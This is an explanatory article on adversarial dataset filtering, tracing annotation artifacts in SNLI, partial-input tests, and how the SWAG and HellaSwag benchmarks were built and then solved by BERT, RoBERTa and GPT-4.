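# Adversarial dataset filtering: SWAG, HellaSwag, AFLite and why filtering has to be repeated

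## How can a model answer a test question correctly without doing the task?

Adversarial filtering is a method for building datasets for training and testing machine-learning models. A researcher runs a model over a pool of candidate test items and removes or replaces the ones it answers too easily, hoping that the remaining items measure the intended skill. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) introduced the name in *SWAG*, along with a dataset of 113,000 questions about what happens next in a video. They did so because several groups had just discovered that models could score well on popular language tests when given only part of each item.

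### Multiple choice, chance and inference

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers, which lets researchers compare models by their scores. Many benchmarks use multiple choice because a program can grade it. One SWAG item begins "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano" and offers four continuations. In the correct one she nervously sets her fingers on the keys, while in a wrong one she watches the dancers from the crowd. A model that picks at random gets 25 percent of such items right, which is called the benchmark's chance accuracy. Chance accuracy depends on the number of options, so a score of 40 percent is modest on a test with four options but four times chance on a test with ten.

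Multiple choice also changes the task from producing a correct answer to telling it apart from the other options, as Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. The options may differ in ways that have nothing to do with the question.

Much of the early evidence comes from a related kind of test, natural language inference (NLI). Each item has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the model has to predict whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. Given the premise "Two dogs are running through a field," the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" must be true (labeled entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true (neutral), and "The pets are sitting on a couch" cannot be true (contradiction).

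Those sentences come from the instructions for the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) presented in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. About 2,500 crowd workers, people doing small paid tasks online, received photo captions as premises and wrote one hypothesis of each kind for every caption. They produced 570,152 sentence pairs, far more than any earlier collection of this type. Because every worker had to supply all three kinds, the labels are almost equally common and guessing gets about a third of them right.

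### How artifacts get into a dataset

An artifact is an unintended pattern in a dataset that gives away the right answer. In SNLI, the patterns come mostly from the habits of the people who wrote the examples. Someone who has to write hundreds of false statements about photos soon finds a formula. Saying that nobody is there works for any picture with a person in it. Saying that the person is asleep also works often, because it rules out activities such as playing football. Many of the captions describe dogs, and a quick way to contradict those is to write about a cat.

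*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) reports that the phrase "nobody is" appears 1,784 times in SNLI's training data, always with the label contradiction. The label is also contradiction for 86 percent of the examples containing "is sleeping" and 85 percent of those containing "a cat". Workers wrote true statements by replacing a specific word with a general one ("animal" for "dog") and neutral statements by adding a purpose or cause that the caption didn't state. Length is also a clue, because the purpose clauses make neutral hypotheses longer. Half of the hypotheses with twelve or more words are neutral.

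Some of these habits probably came from the researchers' instructions. The sample entailment in the SNLI instructions contains the words "animals" and "outdoors", and both are strong signs of entailment in the data. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, looked for this effect in 14 benchmarks and found that workers often copied patterns from the examples in their instructions.

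A model can also learn the styles of individual question writers, since a small number of people often write most of a dataset. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied OpenBookQA, a set of science questions of which one worker had written 24 percent. When a model was tested on questions by workers whose writing was absent from its training data, accuracy fell by as much as 23 percentage points. For the most prolific writers, moving a small portion of a worker's questions into the training data raised accuracy on the rest by 10 to 20 points, which suggests that the model had done worse because it hadn't learned the worker's style, rather than because the questions were harder. The same experiment on MultiNLI, a larger inference dataset that covers several genres of text, showed almost no change in accuracy.

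Each item can still be correct on its own. "Nobody is in a pool" does contradict a caption about a boy in a pool. The problem is that, across the whole dataset, the word "nobody" strongly predicts the label when it should not predict it at all.

### The partial-input test

Researchers normally train a model on one part of a dataset and score it on a test part that they held back. A model that has only memorised its training items will do poorly on the test part, but one that has learned an artifact can still do well, because the same pool of workers wrote both parts and the word "nobody" predicts contradiction equally well in each.

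Deleting a part of each item that the task requires, then testing whether a model still succeeds, does catch it. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on SNLI hypotheses and their labels, with every premise removed. The classifier, fastText, is a simple model that treats a text as a bag of words and pairs of neighbouring words. It labelled 67.0 percent of the test items correctly, compared with 34.3 percent for always giving the most common label. On MultiNLI it reached 53.9 percent, against a baseline of 35.4. Nobody can judge whether a hypothesis follows from a premise without seeing the premise, so any accuracy above the baseline has to come from the hypotheses alone.

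This is a partial-input test. It is usually called "hypothesis-only" for inference data and "choices-only" for multiple choice, where the researcher withholds the question. Newer benchmarks fail it too. Chandak and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on answer options alone. It scored 39 percent on MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark with four options, and 41 percent on the harder MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, so chance is 10 percent. In *Judging by the Cover* (2026), Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues used a much simpler method. They reduced each answer in the two-option version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, to six surface features such as its length and number of negations. A classifier with only those features picked the true answer 68.9 percent of the time.

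Having a machine write the items does not solve the problem. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI scored 72 percent on SNLI and 88 percent on items written by GPT-4. The machine-written hypotheses apparently follow the crowd workers' formulas more consistently than the crowd workers' own hypotheses do.

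A low score on a partial-input test is weaker evidence than a high one. *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference benchmark about Southeast Asian culture, reports hypothesis-only scores of 21 to 29 percent, below the 33.3 percent expected from guessing, and interprets this as a sign of robustness against simple artifacts. That may well be right, but the result depends on the model and how it is used. When Chandak and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B only the answer options from MMLU-Pro, it scored 23 percent before being trained on them and 41 percent afterwards.

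### Embeddings, fine-tuning and the order of the models

A neural network turns a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text (about a thousand numbers for the larger models of 2018 and 2019). Texts with similar content or style tend to get similar embeddings. A linear classifier is one of the simplest models that can be trained on embeddings. For each label, it multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results, then chooses the label with the highest total. AFLite, a filtering algorithm from 2019, uses linear classifiers because training them takes little computation. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest account of the algorithm.

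Fine-tuning takes more computation. The developer first pre-trains a network on a large body of ordinary text, typically by having it predict missing or upcoming words. The developer then trains it for a shorter time on labelled examples of one task, which adjusts all of its internal numbers. If those examples contain artifacts, fine-tuning is the most direct way for a model to learn them.

The models that matter for the history of filtering arrived in quick succession, and their accuracy on MultiNLI roughly indicates their relative strength. ELMo (2018) supplied embeddings to a separate network built for each task, and one such system scored 76.4 percent. OpenAI's GPT (2018), which processes text from left to right and was fine-tuned as a whole, scored 82.1. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) reports 86.7 for the large version of Google's BERT, which uses the context on both sides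 of a word. *DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports 90.2 for RoBERTa (2019), which kept BERT's general design but used much more pre-training text, and 91.1 for Microsoft's DeBERTa, which represents a word's content and position separately. These last two scores are for MultiNLI's development set, on which BERT's score is nearly the same as on the test set.

The general-purpose models behind today's chat assistants came next. They work from instructions in a prompt, sometimes with a few examples, and don't need fine-tuning for each benchmark. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested six Llama and Mistral models on inference datasets. Most results were poor without examples in the prompt, but with a few, the best models reached 80 to 90 percent on some datasets. Developers now rarely report these scores, so the comparison across models stops here. A prompted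 model has had less direct exposure to one dataset's quirks than a fine-tuned BERT, but the GPT-4 hypotheses show that general-purpose models can reproduce similar patterns.

### Two kinds of easy item

Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into an "easy" part, which their hypothesis-only classifier labelled correctly, and a "hard" part, which it did not. The best of three full inference systems, which did receive the premises, scored 93.4 percent on the easy part and 72.7 percent on the hard part. They conclude that such systems rely heavily on artifacts.

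The gap does not quite establish that. An item can be easy because a word gives the label away or because the model has the skill that the item tests, and often both are true. In the earlier example of the dogs in the field, the word "animals" signals entailment, and a classifier can use that clue without seeing the premise. But the item also tests whether a model knows that dogs are animals, which is the sort of knowledge that inference requires. Gururangan and colleagues raise this point themselves.

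Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether a model that can answer from the hypothesis alone still uses the premise when it has one. Their RoBERTa model answered 70 percent of SNLI items correctly from the hypotheses alone and 91 percent from complete items. They took 300 items that a simple or hypothesis-only model had answered correctly and rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. For example, one hypothesis said that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert, and they moved the premise's scene from a green field to the Sahara, which changed the label from contradiction to entailment. A model that ignored premises would keep giving the old label and be wrong. RoBERTa, trained on complete SNLI items with their artifacts, answered between 76 and 90 percent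 of the rewritten items correctly for five of the six possible label changes, but 42 percent for the change from neutral to entailment.

So a model that could use a shortcut may still do the task, at least much of the time, though it is unclear how often. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the comparison to more tasks and datasets and found that models given the full input sometimes rely on cues from only part of it, depending on the task and the data.

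Even the partial-input test is harder to interpret with stronger models. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) reports that GPT-5 answers 55.7 percent of the questions in ARC, a grade-school science benchmark, correctly from the options alone. To find out how models do this, the researchers read 180 traces of written-out reasoning from three other models. Some successes relied on shallow cues. One model picked "car engine" because the other options were things found in a kitchen, and it no longer succeeded when the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove. More often, the models in the traces recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements or worked out what the missing question must have been. When they tried to reconstruct the question, their version matched the real one in 83 percent of the cases where they answered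 correctly and 9 percent of those where they answered incorrectly. The traces may not reflect everything that produced an answer, and the researchers could not rule out that the models had seen some of the questions in training.

Results on medical exams are ambiguous in the same way. In *From Small to Large* (2026), the strongest of twelve models reconstructed about a quarter of the hidden exam questions from their four answer choices. Models that were better at this also tended to score higher on the ordinary test. That could reflect prior exposure, medical knowledge or some questions being easier than others.

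An adversarial filter uses far less information than these studies did. It removes items based on whether a model, called the filter model, answers them correctly. That record doesn't show whether a correct answer came from a giveaway word or a skill. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, acknowledge that filtering can remove items that are easy because of trivial artifacts, but object that it can also remove tests of whole skills that the task requires and the filter model already has. Deleting the item about dogs and animals, for example, removes both a clue to the label and a small test of whether a model knows what a dog is.

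## How does adversarial filtering choose wrong answers, and how did it produce SWAG?

Adversarial filtering (AF), the algorithm that Zellers and colleagues published with SWAG, keeps every question and its correct answer but replaces wrong answers with others from a large machine-written pool until a filter model can no longer pick out the correct answer. This only partly avoids Bowman and Dahl's objection that filtering removes tests of real skills, because AF can also replace wrong answers that are easy to reject using those skills. For example, common sense is enough to reject an answer in which a man eats his motorcycle, even if the text contains no artifact.

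### What makes a dataset adversarial

A dataset is adversarial for a model, in the sense that Zellers and colleagues give the word, if the model does badly on it even after training on other items from the same dataset. To make this exact, they imagine taking out one item, training the model on all the others, and measuring its loss on the missing one. The loss is a penalty that grows as the model gives the right answer a lower probability. Doing this for every item and averaging gives

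I(D, f) = (1/N) × Σᵢ L(f₋ᵢ, item i)

where D is the dataset, f is the type of model, N is the number of items, L is the loss, and f₋ᵢ is the model trained on everything except item i. The dataset is adversarial for f if I is high.

I is high when what the model learned from the other items helps little on the one left out, so an artifact shared across items keeps it low.

The definition depends on f, so a dataset can be adversarial for a weak model and easy for a stronger one. It also measures only difficulty, so a dataset with random labels would be adversarial for every model and useless as a test. Ensuring that the answers are right takes a separate check, which paid workers did for SWAG.

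Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) point out in *HellaSwag* that earlier work on adversarial examples mostly used test sets that differed from the training data. A developer could therefore blame a model's failure on its never having seen similar examples. With AF, a model can train on tens of thousands of filtered questions and still fail on more of the same kind.

### One round of filtering

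Computing I directly would take one training run per item, which for SWAG means more than 100,000 runs. Even then it would not show which wrong endings to use, because changing the endings of one question changes what the model learns about all the others. AF therefore works by repeated small improvements. Each question starts with a handful of wrong endings from its pool, and each round goes as follows:

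1. Split the questions at random into a training part (80 percent) and a test part (20 percent).
2. Train the filter model on the training part to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
3. For each question in the test part, use the filter model to score the real ending and the current wrong endings. Any wrong ending that scores below the real one counts as easy.
4. Replace two of the easy endings with unused candidates from the same question's pool that score higher than the endings they replace.

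The rounds continue until the filter model's accuracy settles.

Suppose the filter model gives a question's real ending a score of 0.60 and its three wrong endings scores of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70. The endings at 0.10 and 0.20 are easy because they score below the real ending. The pool has two unused candidates that score higher than these, at 0.50 and 0.65, so AF swaps them in. The three wrong endings now score 0.50, 0.65 and 0.70.

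The new ending at 0.50 still scores below the real one, which is allowed because a replacement only has to outscore the ending it replaces. Zellers and colleagues describe the replacements in their text as endings that the model misclassifies, which would rule out the candidate at 0.50, but their printed algorithm has only the weaker condition. That condition lets the question get harder even when nothing in the pool beats the real ending.

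The model was already getting this question wrong before the swap, because one wrong ending scored 0.70. AF still improves the other two, which is useful because the next filter model will give different scores. If that model scored the 0.70 ending at only 0.30, whether it got the question wrong would depend on the other two.

Training a new filter model on a new split in every round also keeps AF from collecting endings that fool only one particular trained model. AF ran for about 140 rounds to produce SWAG. Each question lands in the test part in about one round in five, so AF had roughly 28 chances to revise it, changing at most two of its nine wrong endings each time.

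### From a video caption to 1,023 candidates

SWAG's questions come from pairs of consecutive video captions. About 51,000 pairs describe YouTube clips of everyday activities, such as gymnastics or playing the guitar, and about 62,000 describe scenes from films. The models get only the text. Film captions can be far apart in time, so the researchers dropped any pair separated by more than 25 seconds.

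In an example pair from Zellers and colleagues, the first caption is "The mixer creams the butter" and the second is "Sugar is added to the mixing bowl". A parser, a program that analyses grammar, splits the second caption after its subject. The question becomes the first caption followed by "Sugar", and the correct answer is "is added to the mixing bowl". Nobody writes the correct answers for the test, so the habits that crowd workers showed in SNLI can't affect them.

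The wrong answers come from the generator, an LSTM, which is a type of language model that processes text one word at a time and keeps a running memory of what came before. The researchers trained it on books and then on the video captions. For the sugar question, it produced endings such as "is put on top of the vegetables", "is placed in the oven" and "is using a red sponge to add eggs and parsley". These endings suited the researchers because the words are on topic but the event often makes little physical sense.

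The generator produced 1,023 different endings for each question. AF needs a pool that large because it rejects nearly everything, and here it kept only nine. The researchers trained five generators on different portions of the data, so that none produced endings for a question whose real ending was in its training data. They also avoided beam search, a common text-generation method that looks for the most probable sentence as a whole. Beam search makes text more predictable than human writing, and a classifier can easily detect the difference.

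The researchers first picked wrong endings using simple rules based on the probability a language model assigned them. Models could still exploit the result, so the researchers switched to adversarial filtering (AF), whose filter they could retrain as the endings changed.

### A filter that judges style

The filter model for SWAG consists of four small models:

- A multilayer perceptron, which is a basic neural network, receives the lengths of the context and the ending and several measures of perplexity, meaning how surprising a text is to a language model. It also receives the probability of the last word, because the generator stops at 25 words or punctuation marks and sometimes breaks off in mid-sentence.
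- A bag-of-words model averages the embeddings of the words in the second sentence and ignores their order.
- A convolutional network looks for patterns in short runs of two to five words in the second sentence.
- An LSTM reads the second sentence with only the 100 most common words left in place. A label such as "noun" or "verb" stands in for every other word, so this model can learn about sentence structure but very little about content.

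A further small network combines the four outputs into one score, and the researchers train all the parts together in each round.

Three of the four models don't receive the first caption, and the perceptron receives only its length and perplexity. This makes it hard for the filter to judge whether placing sugar in the oven makes sense after someone has creamed the butter. Zellers and colleagues designed it this way because they reasoned that style should not predict whether an event happens next in a video, so a model that can find the real ending by its style must be using an artifact.

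The SWAG paper considers a broader definition of artifact that would include unlikely events, such as riding a horse using a hose, which is implausible whatever came before. It filters only for stylistic artifacts instead. Knowing that people don't steer horses with hoses is common sense, so a filter that removed such endings would have removed part of what SWAG tests.

Style and content aren't completely separate, though. One of the perceptron's inputs is the perplexity of the ending given the context, which tends to be lower when the ending fits.

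At the start, the filter model found the real ending in about 60 percent of held-out questions. To save computation, the researchers ran the first 100 rounds with the perceptron alone. Those rounds reduced the perceptron's accuracy but weren't enough to lower the accuracy of the four models combined, which fell close to chance only after the other three joined the filtering. Evidently, an ending can have a normal length and perplexity and still be recognizable as wrong from its words or their order. Wrong endings could also be recognizable from patterns that none of the four models could detect.

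### What the workers found

A worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, was shown five of the nine remaining endings along with the real one. The worker labelled each of the six as likely, unlikely or gibberish, and chose the best and second best.

Workers labelled a third of the machine-written endings likely, and in 46.5 percent of cases they chose one as the best ending, ahead of the real one. AF selects machine-written endings that score well, and some score well because they are good endings. Without the workers' check, many SWAG questions would have had more than one defensible answer.

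If the worker ranked the real ending first or second, which happened 73.7 percent of the time, the researchers kept it as the correct answer. They threw out machine-written endings that the worker called gibberish or the best of the six. Where four usable wrong endings remained, they set aside the one the worker found most likely and kept the other three.

When a worker ranked a machine-written ending first and the real one second, the researchers added an extra training question with the machine-written ending as its correct answer. The generator wrote all four options in 25,618 questions, about a third of SWAG's training set. The researchers left such questions out of the validation and test sets.

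In a first batch of 1,000 questions, pairs of workers agreed 72 percent of the time on whether an ending was best, second best or neither. The researchers considered this high enough to use one worker per question for the other 112,000, with periodic checks. That kept the cost of the whole dataset to $23,000, but most questions were decided by a single worker's judgement.

Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Situations With Adversarial Generations* gives an example of a finished question. A man rides a motorcycle down a hall and into an elevator. In the correct ending, he leaves the building and rides into a casino, where he performs tricks for onlookers. In the wrong endings, he "looks at a mirror in the mirror", stops to listen to a cup of coffee, or pulls a bag out of his pocket and gives it to someone's grandma. The casino is not the most predictable next event, but a reader could reject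 at least the mirror and coffee endings without knowing anything about the motorcycle.

### How hard SWAG was in 2018

The finished dataset has 113,557 questions, with 73,546 for training, 20,006 for validation and 20,005 for testing. It mostly lacks the crude clues that revealed answers in SNLI. Always choosing the shortest ending gets 27.0 percent of the test questions right, slightly better than guessing. The single words that best predict an answer are rare. For example, "dotted" is associated with a correct ending 77 percent of the time but occurs only about ten times.

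FastText, the simple classifier that did so well on SNLI's hypotheses, scored 29.0 percent on SWAG. This low score is weaker evidence than it looks because the filter included a bag-of-words model and a model of short word sequences. Together, these cover much of what fastText can learn, so AF had in effect selected endings that fastText would struggle to classify.

More capable models did better. The best, ESIM+ELMo, scored 59.2 percent. It combines ELMo's embeddings with a network designed for inference that compares two texts word by word. A majority vote of five workers scored 88 percent on a sample of 100 questions, while a single worker scored 82.8 percent. The human figure is approximate because the sample was small, and it is probably slightly too high because a question entered the test set only if an earlier worker had ranked the real ending first or second.

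Still, bad questions don't explain most of the gap. The researchers took 100 validation questions that ESIM+ELMo had answered incorrectly and asked workers to choose between the real ending and the model's choice. They chose the real ending 94 percent of the time. In one of these questions, an old man is riding a small bumper car. The model gave a 77 percent probability to the ending in which several people get "in the parking lot", and 7 percent to the correct one, in which they get stuck with other bumper cars. The model had apparently learned to associate cars with parking lots, but not how bumper cars differ from other cars.

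### The artifacts that probably remained

The researchers also ran partial-input tests. The figures below are test accuracies, in percent, for models trained on questions with real correct endings. GloVe gives each word the same embedding wherever it occurs, while ELMo's embeddings depend on the surrounding words.

| Model | Ending only | Whole second sentence | Both sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
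| LSTM with GloVe | 31.8 | 32.4 | 43.6 |
| LSTM with ELMo | 42.9 | 46.7 | 50.6 |
| ESIM with GloVe | not tested | 35.1 | 52.7 |
| ESIM with ELMo | not tested | 45.7 | 59.2 |

The LSTM given only the endings improved from 31.8 to 42.9 percent when ELMo replaced GloVe. The endings had not changed, so ELMo must have helped the model use patterns it mostly could not use with GloVe. ESIM+ELMo scored 45.7 percent without the first caption, about 60 percent of the way from chance to its full score.

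Some of that success may come from common sense rather than artifacts. But Zellers and colleagues warned that "subtle artifacts still likely remain", because their filter judged only style and concentrated on the second sentence. They suspected that the stronger models, particularly those with ELMo, were already using these artifacts. Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018) inspected the data in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* and found that the machine-written endings still contained repeated words and other signs of the generator.

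One way around this is to avoid using a generator. *PerCoR* (Alikhani, Bagherifard and colleagues, 2025), a Persian benchmark of 106,000 sentence-completion questions, takes its wrong endings from the correct endings of other questions. Every option was therefore written by a person, but the wrong ones were written for a different context.

To find wrong endings close enough to be confusing, the researchers scored each candidate by comparing embeddings. The score is a weighted average of the candidate's similarity to the start of the sentence, to the correct ending, and to the two joined together. They tried 30 settings of the weights and kept the one that gave GPT-4o-mini, their filter model, the lowest accuracy on a development set. For each question, they then drew three wrong endings at random from the 20 highest-scoring candidates.

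This is a much coarser search than AF's, since it adjusts a few weights for the whole dataset instead of testing individual endings. It also can't detect when a borrowed ending happens to fit its new context, and Alikhani and colleagues acknowledge that people may still have to remove ambiguous questions. Human annotators scored 89 percent on the resulting benchmark and OpenAI's o3 scored 92, so avoiding machine-written endings did not stop strong models from doing well.

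For SWAG, Zellers and colleagues proposed a different remedy, rerunning AF as better generators and filter models became available. BERT soon gave them reason to do so by scoring above 86 percent on the dataset.

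## Why did BERT solve SWAG, and what did HellaSwag change?

BERT-Large scored 86.3 percent on SWAG's test set in October 2018, within months of the dataset's release. OpenAI's GPT had scored 78.0, and ESIM+ELMo had scored 59.2. A single expert had scored 85, and the workers' majority vote had scored 88, so BERT was about as accurate as people.

Devlin and colleagues did little to adapt BERT to the task. They gave it each question four times, once with each ending attached to the context, and added one list of weights to turn its output into a score for that ending. They then fine-tuned BERT for three passes over the training questions.

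A New York Times headline read "finally, a machine that can finish your sentence". Zellers and colleagues subtitled their HellaSwag paper "Can a Machine Really Finish Your Sentence?" and began it by investigating what BERT had learned.

### What BERT had learned from SWAG

BERT was pre-trained on Wikipedia and books, while SWAG's questions come from video captions. To find out how much BERT could do before it had seen many captions, the researchers fine-tuned it on training sets of different sizes. With only 64 questions, it passed 59 percent accuracy, which ESIM+ELMo had reached only with the whole training set. But BERT needed more than 16,000 questions to approach human accuracy, and more questions beyond that helped little.

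Pre-training had evidently given BERT a large head start. The thousands of further questions could have taught it about everyday events, or about patterns found only in SWAG. To tell these apart, Zellers and colleagues trained and tested BERT on versions of SWAG with information removed:

- With complete questions, BERT scored 86.7 percent on the validation set.
- With the endings alone, it scored 74.8 percent.
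- With the context intact but the words of each ending in random order, it lost less than 10 points.
- With shuffled endings and no context, it scored 60.4 percent.

The last score is slightly higher than ESIM+ELMo's score on complete questions. Without the scene or the word order, a model can't work out what happens next. It can only use the words that appear in each ending. Some of those words may still reveal an absurd event, as "horse" and "hose" would in the example from the SWAG paper, but absurdity seems unlikely to account for most of the 60 percent. The researchers concluded that BERT and similar models are "rapid surface learners", which mainly pick up a dataset's stylistic patterns during fine-tuning.

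The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. Srikanth and Rudinger later showed, for inference data, that a model that could answer from part of an item may still use the rest when it is available. BERT's 74.8 percent on endings alone shows that the endings are often enough to identify the right answer, but it doesn't show how BERT answered those questions when it also had the context.

Fine-tuning may also matter less than the researchers thought. In *Pre-training Is (Almost) All You Need*, Tamborrino, Pellicanò and colleagues (2020) tested RoBERTa, BERT's successor, without training it on SWAG. They hid the words of each ending one at a time, recorded the probability RoBERTa gave to each hidden word, and averaged the logarithms. The ending with the highest average counted as the model's answer. This method picked the right ending 60.6 percent of the time without the context and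 72.5 percent with it. They attribute this to RoBERTa's pre-training on text written by people, which leads it to give human-written endings higher probabilities than machine-written ones. If so, a strong model can exploit much of the difference between real and generated endings before any training on SWAG.

### Why a stronger filter was not enough

Zellers and colleagues tried to fix the problem by running AF again on video captions, with BERT as the filter model. They tested two sets of wrong endings, one generated by the LSTM used for SWAG and the other by a GPT model they had fine-tuned for the purpose. In each round, they reset BERT-Large to its pre-trained state, fine-tuned it on the current questions and replaced the endings that it easily classified as wrong.

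With the LSTM's endings, BERT's accuracy stopped falling at about 75 percent. With GPT's endings, it fell below 30 percent, close to chance.

AF can only choose among the endings in its pool. If nearly every ending the LSTM writes has some feature that BERT can recognize, replacing the easiest endings only brings in others with a fainter version of the same feature. The accuracy of SWAG's original filter fell close to chance on this pool because its four small models couldn't detect what BERT could. If SWAG's old pool had been refiltered with BERT, BERT would therefore still have chosen correctly about three times out of four.

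A better generator wasn't enough on its own either, since filtering GPT's endings with SWAG's old filter lowered BERT's accuracy only slightly. HellaSwag needed both a generator whose endings BERT could misclassify as human-written and a filter strong enough to select them from the pool.

### How the researchers built HellaSwag

HellaSwag is short for "Harder Endings, Longer contexts, and Low-shot Activities for Situations With Adversarial Generations". It has the same format as SWAG and also uses ActivityNet Captions, which describe everyday activities on video. It replaces SWAG's film captions with passages from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles on subjects from making an origami owl to surviving a bank robbery. The researchers collected 80,000 WikiHow contexts of at most three sentences each, along with the paragraphs that follow them.

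As in SWAG, the right answer in HellaSwag is the text that actually came next. To generate the wrong answers, the researchers fine-tuned GPT on each source to imitate its style, then randomly sampled words from the model's predicted probabilities. For WikiHow, they excluded the least likely words at each step, which together held 2 percent of the probability, because such words can make a longer text incoherent.

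HellaSwag used BERT-Large as the filter model. Each round varied the learning rate (the size of the model's training adjustments) and chose at random between a version of BERT that distinguishes capital letters and one that doesn't. Sometimes training failed and BERT ended at about 25 percent accuracy, the level of random guessing. HellaSwag replaced no endings in those rounds, because random guesses give no information about which endings are easy.

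The effect of AF depended heavily on the length of the endings. On WikiHow questions, BERT's accuracy began at 70 to 90 percent, and AF reduced it to about 35 percent for one-sentence endings, 40 percent for two sentences and 50 percent for three. A longer ending gives GPT more chances to make a mistake that BERT can detect. People can detect more mistakes too, which is useful because a test of common sense should be easy for them. HellaSwag uses two-sentence endings as a compromise and describes this as a "Goldilocks zone", in which the text is nonsense to a person but often passes the filter.

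ActivityNet shows what happens when endings are too short. Its endings average 13 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 41 for WikiHow's two-sentence endings. After filtering, and before any human check, the results were as follows:

| Source | BERT-Large | People |
|---|---|---|
| ActivityNet | 25.5% | 60% |
| WikiHow | 41.1% | 93.5% |

Adversarial filtering had made the ActivityNet questions as hard as possible for BERT, but people also got four in ten of them wrong, presumably because many of GPT's short endings were reasonable continuations.

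The researchers fixed this with several rounds of human checking. As with SWAG, each worker rated the real ending and five machine-written ones. The researchers kept the three wrong endings that workers rated lowest, replaced the other two with new ones from the pool, and passed the question on. They gave more weight to workers with a good record and dropped those who tended to prefer machine-written endings. Finally, they kept the 25,000 ActivityNet contexts and 45,000 WikiHow contexts on which workers most reliably chose the real ending. Human accuracy on ActivityNet rose to 94 percent.

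These rounds also made the questions easier for BERT, whose accuracy on ActivityNet rose from 25.5 percent before the checks to 51.7 percent on the final test set. Some of the rise may come from longer training, since the researchers fine-tuned BERT for ten passes on the finished data but only three during filtering. But the human checks favored wrong endings that workers found implausible, and BERT could evidently reject more of those too. Filtering and human checks work against each other whenever people and the model reject endings for some of the same reasons.

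People do well on HellaSwag partly because the researchers discarded the contexts on which people did badly. That is a reasonable way to get questions with clear answers, but it means the human score doesn't measure how well people predict events in general.

### The first results

BERT-Large scored 47.3 percent on HellaSwag's final test set, the highest of any model tested, although it had also been used to filter the dataset. GPT scored 41.7 percent and ESIM+ELMo scored 33.3 percent. A majority vote of five crowd workers scored 95.6 percent.

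About half of the test questions came from activities and how-to categories that were absent from the training set. BERT scored 45.0 percent on these and 49.7 percent on the familiar categories. This gap is much smaller than the gap between BERT and human accuracy, so unfamiliar subjects were not BERT's main difficulty.

BERT's mistakes often looked like word association. One WikiHow passage advises students to blame unfinished homework on technology, such as a computer crash. The real ending adds that most people, including the teacher, have had such problems. BERT gave that ending a probability of 29 percent and gave 62 percent to one about flying at high speed on a plane, needing a traffic report and having a laptop that won't charge. The second ending mentions more technology but makes no sense. In another question, about a man sharpening a knife on a bench stone, BERT gave essentially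 all the probability to an ending in which he uses the knife to smooth the stone.

Zellers and colleagues also trained BERT on each dataset and tested it on the other. The model trained on SWAG scored 34.6 percent on HellaSwag, about 12 points below one trained on HellaSwag itself. The model trained on HellaSwag scored about 15 points lower on SWAG than one trained on SWAG. The SWAG model scored 28 percent on WikiHow text, which was missing from its training, while the HellaSwag model scored 69 percent on film captions, which were missing from its own.

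The researchers took the 28 percent as a sign that a model hardly needed general common sense to solve SWAG. If BERT had learned from SWAG how everyday events unfold, some of that knowledge should have helped it with how-to articles. The comparison is not entirely fair, because BERT scored only 45 percent on WikiHow even after training on it. The result for film captions is harder to dismiss. A model trained on HellaSwag's more difficult endings could reject many of SWAG's easier ones, even though it had never trained on that kind of text.

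### How long HellaSwag held

In the paper, the researchers plotted the accuracy of existing models against the computation used to pre-train them, converted to hours on a fast consumer graphics card, and extended the trend to human level. The result was about a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years on a single card. They called the estimate rough, and it assumed no improvements in algorithms or hardware.

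The public leaderboard that Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) set up lists BERT-Large's score under 19 May 2019. RoBERTa's appears 67 days later.

| Date | Model | All questions | ActivityNet | WikiHow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | BERT-Large | 47.3 | 51.7 | 45.0 |
| July 2019 | Grover-Mega (University of Washington) | 75.4 | 64.8 | 81.2 |
| July 2019 | RoBERTa (Facebook) | 85.2 | 74.6 | 90.9 |
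| March 2020 | ALUM (Microsoft) | 85.6 | 77.1 | 90.1 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4, base model (OpenAI) | 95.3 | 90.1 | 98.0 |
| | People | 95.6 | 94.0 | 96.5 |

RoBERTa closed more than three quarters of the gap between BERT and people, using the same general design as BERT and much more pre-training text. This doesn't strictly refute the forecast, which included the caveat that better methods could change the outcome, but the forecast failed almost immediately as a guide to how long the benchmark would last. It was extrapolated from the results of a handful of early models, which could not show how much more a similar network would learn from more text and better training.

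The last 10 points took much longer. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) still lists ALUM's 85.6 percent as the best earlier result from a model trained specifically for the benchmark, and gives 85.5 percent for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 reached 95.3 percent without such fine-tuning, with ten solved examples in its prompt. It also received all four endings together and picked a letter, so it could compare them directly, whereas BERT had scored each ending separately.

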